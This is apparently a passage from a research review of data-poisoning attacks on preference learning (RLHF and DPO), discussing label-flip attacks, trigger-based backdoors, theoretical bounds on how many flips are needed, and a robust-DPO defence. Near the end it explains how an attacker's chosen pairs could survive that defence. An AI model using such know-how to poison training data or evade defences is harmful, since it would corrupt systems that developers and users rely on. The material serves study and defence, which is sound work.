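| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 99% |

With one run and one target, the difference between 93% and 93.5% is not meaningful, but the jump from below 1% is far too large to be chance. The jump also makes sense, because on this dataset the attack had pushed answers to the very top of the ranking. On Reacher and Walker2d, the attack lifted the target only to the middle, so the same training step might well have had no effect.

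Even so, the result doesn't predict what a poisoned robot would do. An attack on a chatbot succeeds in one response if the chatbot produces the target answer, whereas a robot has to choose hundreds of actions in a row, and the reward model scores each of them in situations that may be very different from those in the labelled clips.

### Reasons to doubt the control results

The labels in control tasks come from a simulator rather than from people's opinions, so the data can't show whether a reviewer would mistake a poisoned label for an honest preference. However, the defences that Wu and colleagues tested did not use the true reward, so its availability gave them no advantage. The attack also needed to poison a smaller share of the labels when the researchers switched to human annotations. The data and the model size changed along with the source of the labels, so this comparison can't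 isolate the effect of human disagreement, but it is evidence against the idea that human labels would have protected the reward model.

The random clips are a more serious problem, though they are partly defensible because the 2017 human-feedback experiments also began with clips of an untrained agent. An attacker who was present from the start would therefore see similar clips. But a later attacker would see skilled behaviour, and nobody in these studies flipped labels to rank it lower. The attacks on the reward signal don't show whether that would work, since they involve no clips or labels.

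If a constant reward is enough to train a good agent on recorded data from skilled agents, a poisoned reward model probably would be too, and the attack would appear to have failed. Anyone who tests poisoning on such data needs to check this first.

Six tasks and very small networks are also a narrow basis for generalizing. Success rates differed so much across the three robots that the rate on a seventh task could be almost anything. The effect of network size is harder to judge from Wu and colleagues' data. On product recommendations, the attack reached 100% promotion with a 5% budget against a neural network but needed 10% against a simple linear model, which might suggest that larger models are easier to poison.

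*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 widely used language models with two types of attack on their preference data, across eight scenarios. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the effect of size differed between model families. Without a consistent trend, a result from a network with 32 units can't be extrapolated to a language model on the basis of size.

Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack, so the effect changes smoothly, with no threshold below which poisoning suddenly stops working. Wu and colleagues' language-model attack could not have shown such a relationship, because it had already reached 100% success with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

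PoisonBench also covers a danger that the control experiments leave out. Some poisoned models behave normally until a trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt, sets off the attacker's chosen behaviour. Triggers that were not in the poisoned data also set it off. A control version might be a robot that walks well until it sees a certain marking on the floor. Its average return over ordinary episodes would not drop, so lost return, the measure that makes control tasks attractive, would not reveal the attack.

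### How many labels an attacker needs in theory

Experiments show how many labels were enough for an attack to work on one dataset. Theorists have tried to work out what that number depends on, but have had to use models much simpler than a real chatbot. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) prove upper and lower bounds on how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to bring the trained policy close to a target policy.

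They compare the familiar way of learning from preferences, which uses a reward model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers often use for language models. DPO adjusts the model itself to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. Both methods can include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this training.

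In this analysis, the number of invented comparisons needed depends on the amount and distribution of honest data and, when there is a penalty, on how far the target lies from the reference policy. Under attack, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference than the route through a reward model does, and more so when the target is farther away. The results assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the attacker knows everything about the system, and that the attacker can invent pairs of answers that differ in any way required, which would be hard with real text.

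The attacker that Wu and colleagues studied can only flip labels that already exist. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a lower bound for that case, using DPO and a similarly simple policy. Each answer is a list of features with a length of at most 1, so the features of two answers differ by at most 2. One flip can then push the training gradient by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model near its reference. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the honest training loss at the target policy, the number of flips must satisfy

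$$\text{flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

The size of $g^\dagger$ measures how hard the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. If it is 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. Doubling the dataset with more comparisons of the same kind roughly doubles both the size of $g^\dagger$ and the minimum number of flips. This fits the result of Nika and colleagues, as summarised in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, that the requirement grows in proportion to the original dataset.

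This is consistent with 90 labels being enough on the 30,000-pair dataset, because the attackers have different goals. The theorists' attacker wants to control the model's behavior everywhere, so every honest comparison counteracts the attack, while Wu and colleagues' attacker wants to change one answer, so only comparisons with similar answers do.

The attacker's goal also affects which datasets are easy to attack. Wu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of their language-model data to near-identical answers. But in experiments on artificial data and on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons between written answers, a fast label-flipping method from the theoretical study did much better when the comparisons were less alike. An attacker who wants a precise overall result has to choose flips whose effects add up to that result, which is harder if many pairs shift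 the model in almost the same direction.

Yang, Xu and Lai, who designed that attack, have since worked on a defence. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that the largest push a flip can give depends only on the two answers, not on which one the label favours. Each pair's score is $\beta$ times the distance between the features of its two answers, so a developer can compute every score before training, without knowing which labels are false. If the developer expects at most $K$ flips, the method drops the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. A gentler version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

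Yang and colleagues tested both versions on three public preference datasets, mostly with the same simple kind of policy, and ran a preliminary check with small neural networks. Dropping pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the high-scoring ones, while the gentler version gave a smoother trade-off between resisting attacks and keeping honest information. However, dropping pairs removes the ones whose answers differ most, and most of their labels are usually honest.

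Their guarantee limits how far the trained policy as a whole can drift from the one that honest labels would have produced. An attacker promoting a single answer chooses pairs that resemble it, and those pairs may have unremarkable scores and survive the trimming. The policy could then change little on average and still favor the attacker's answer.
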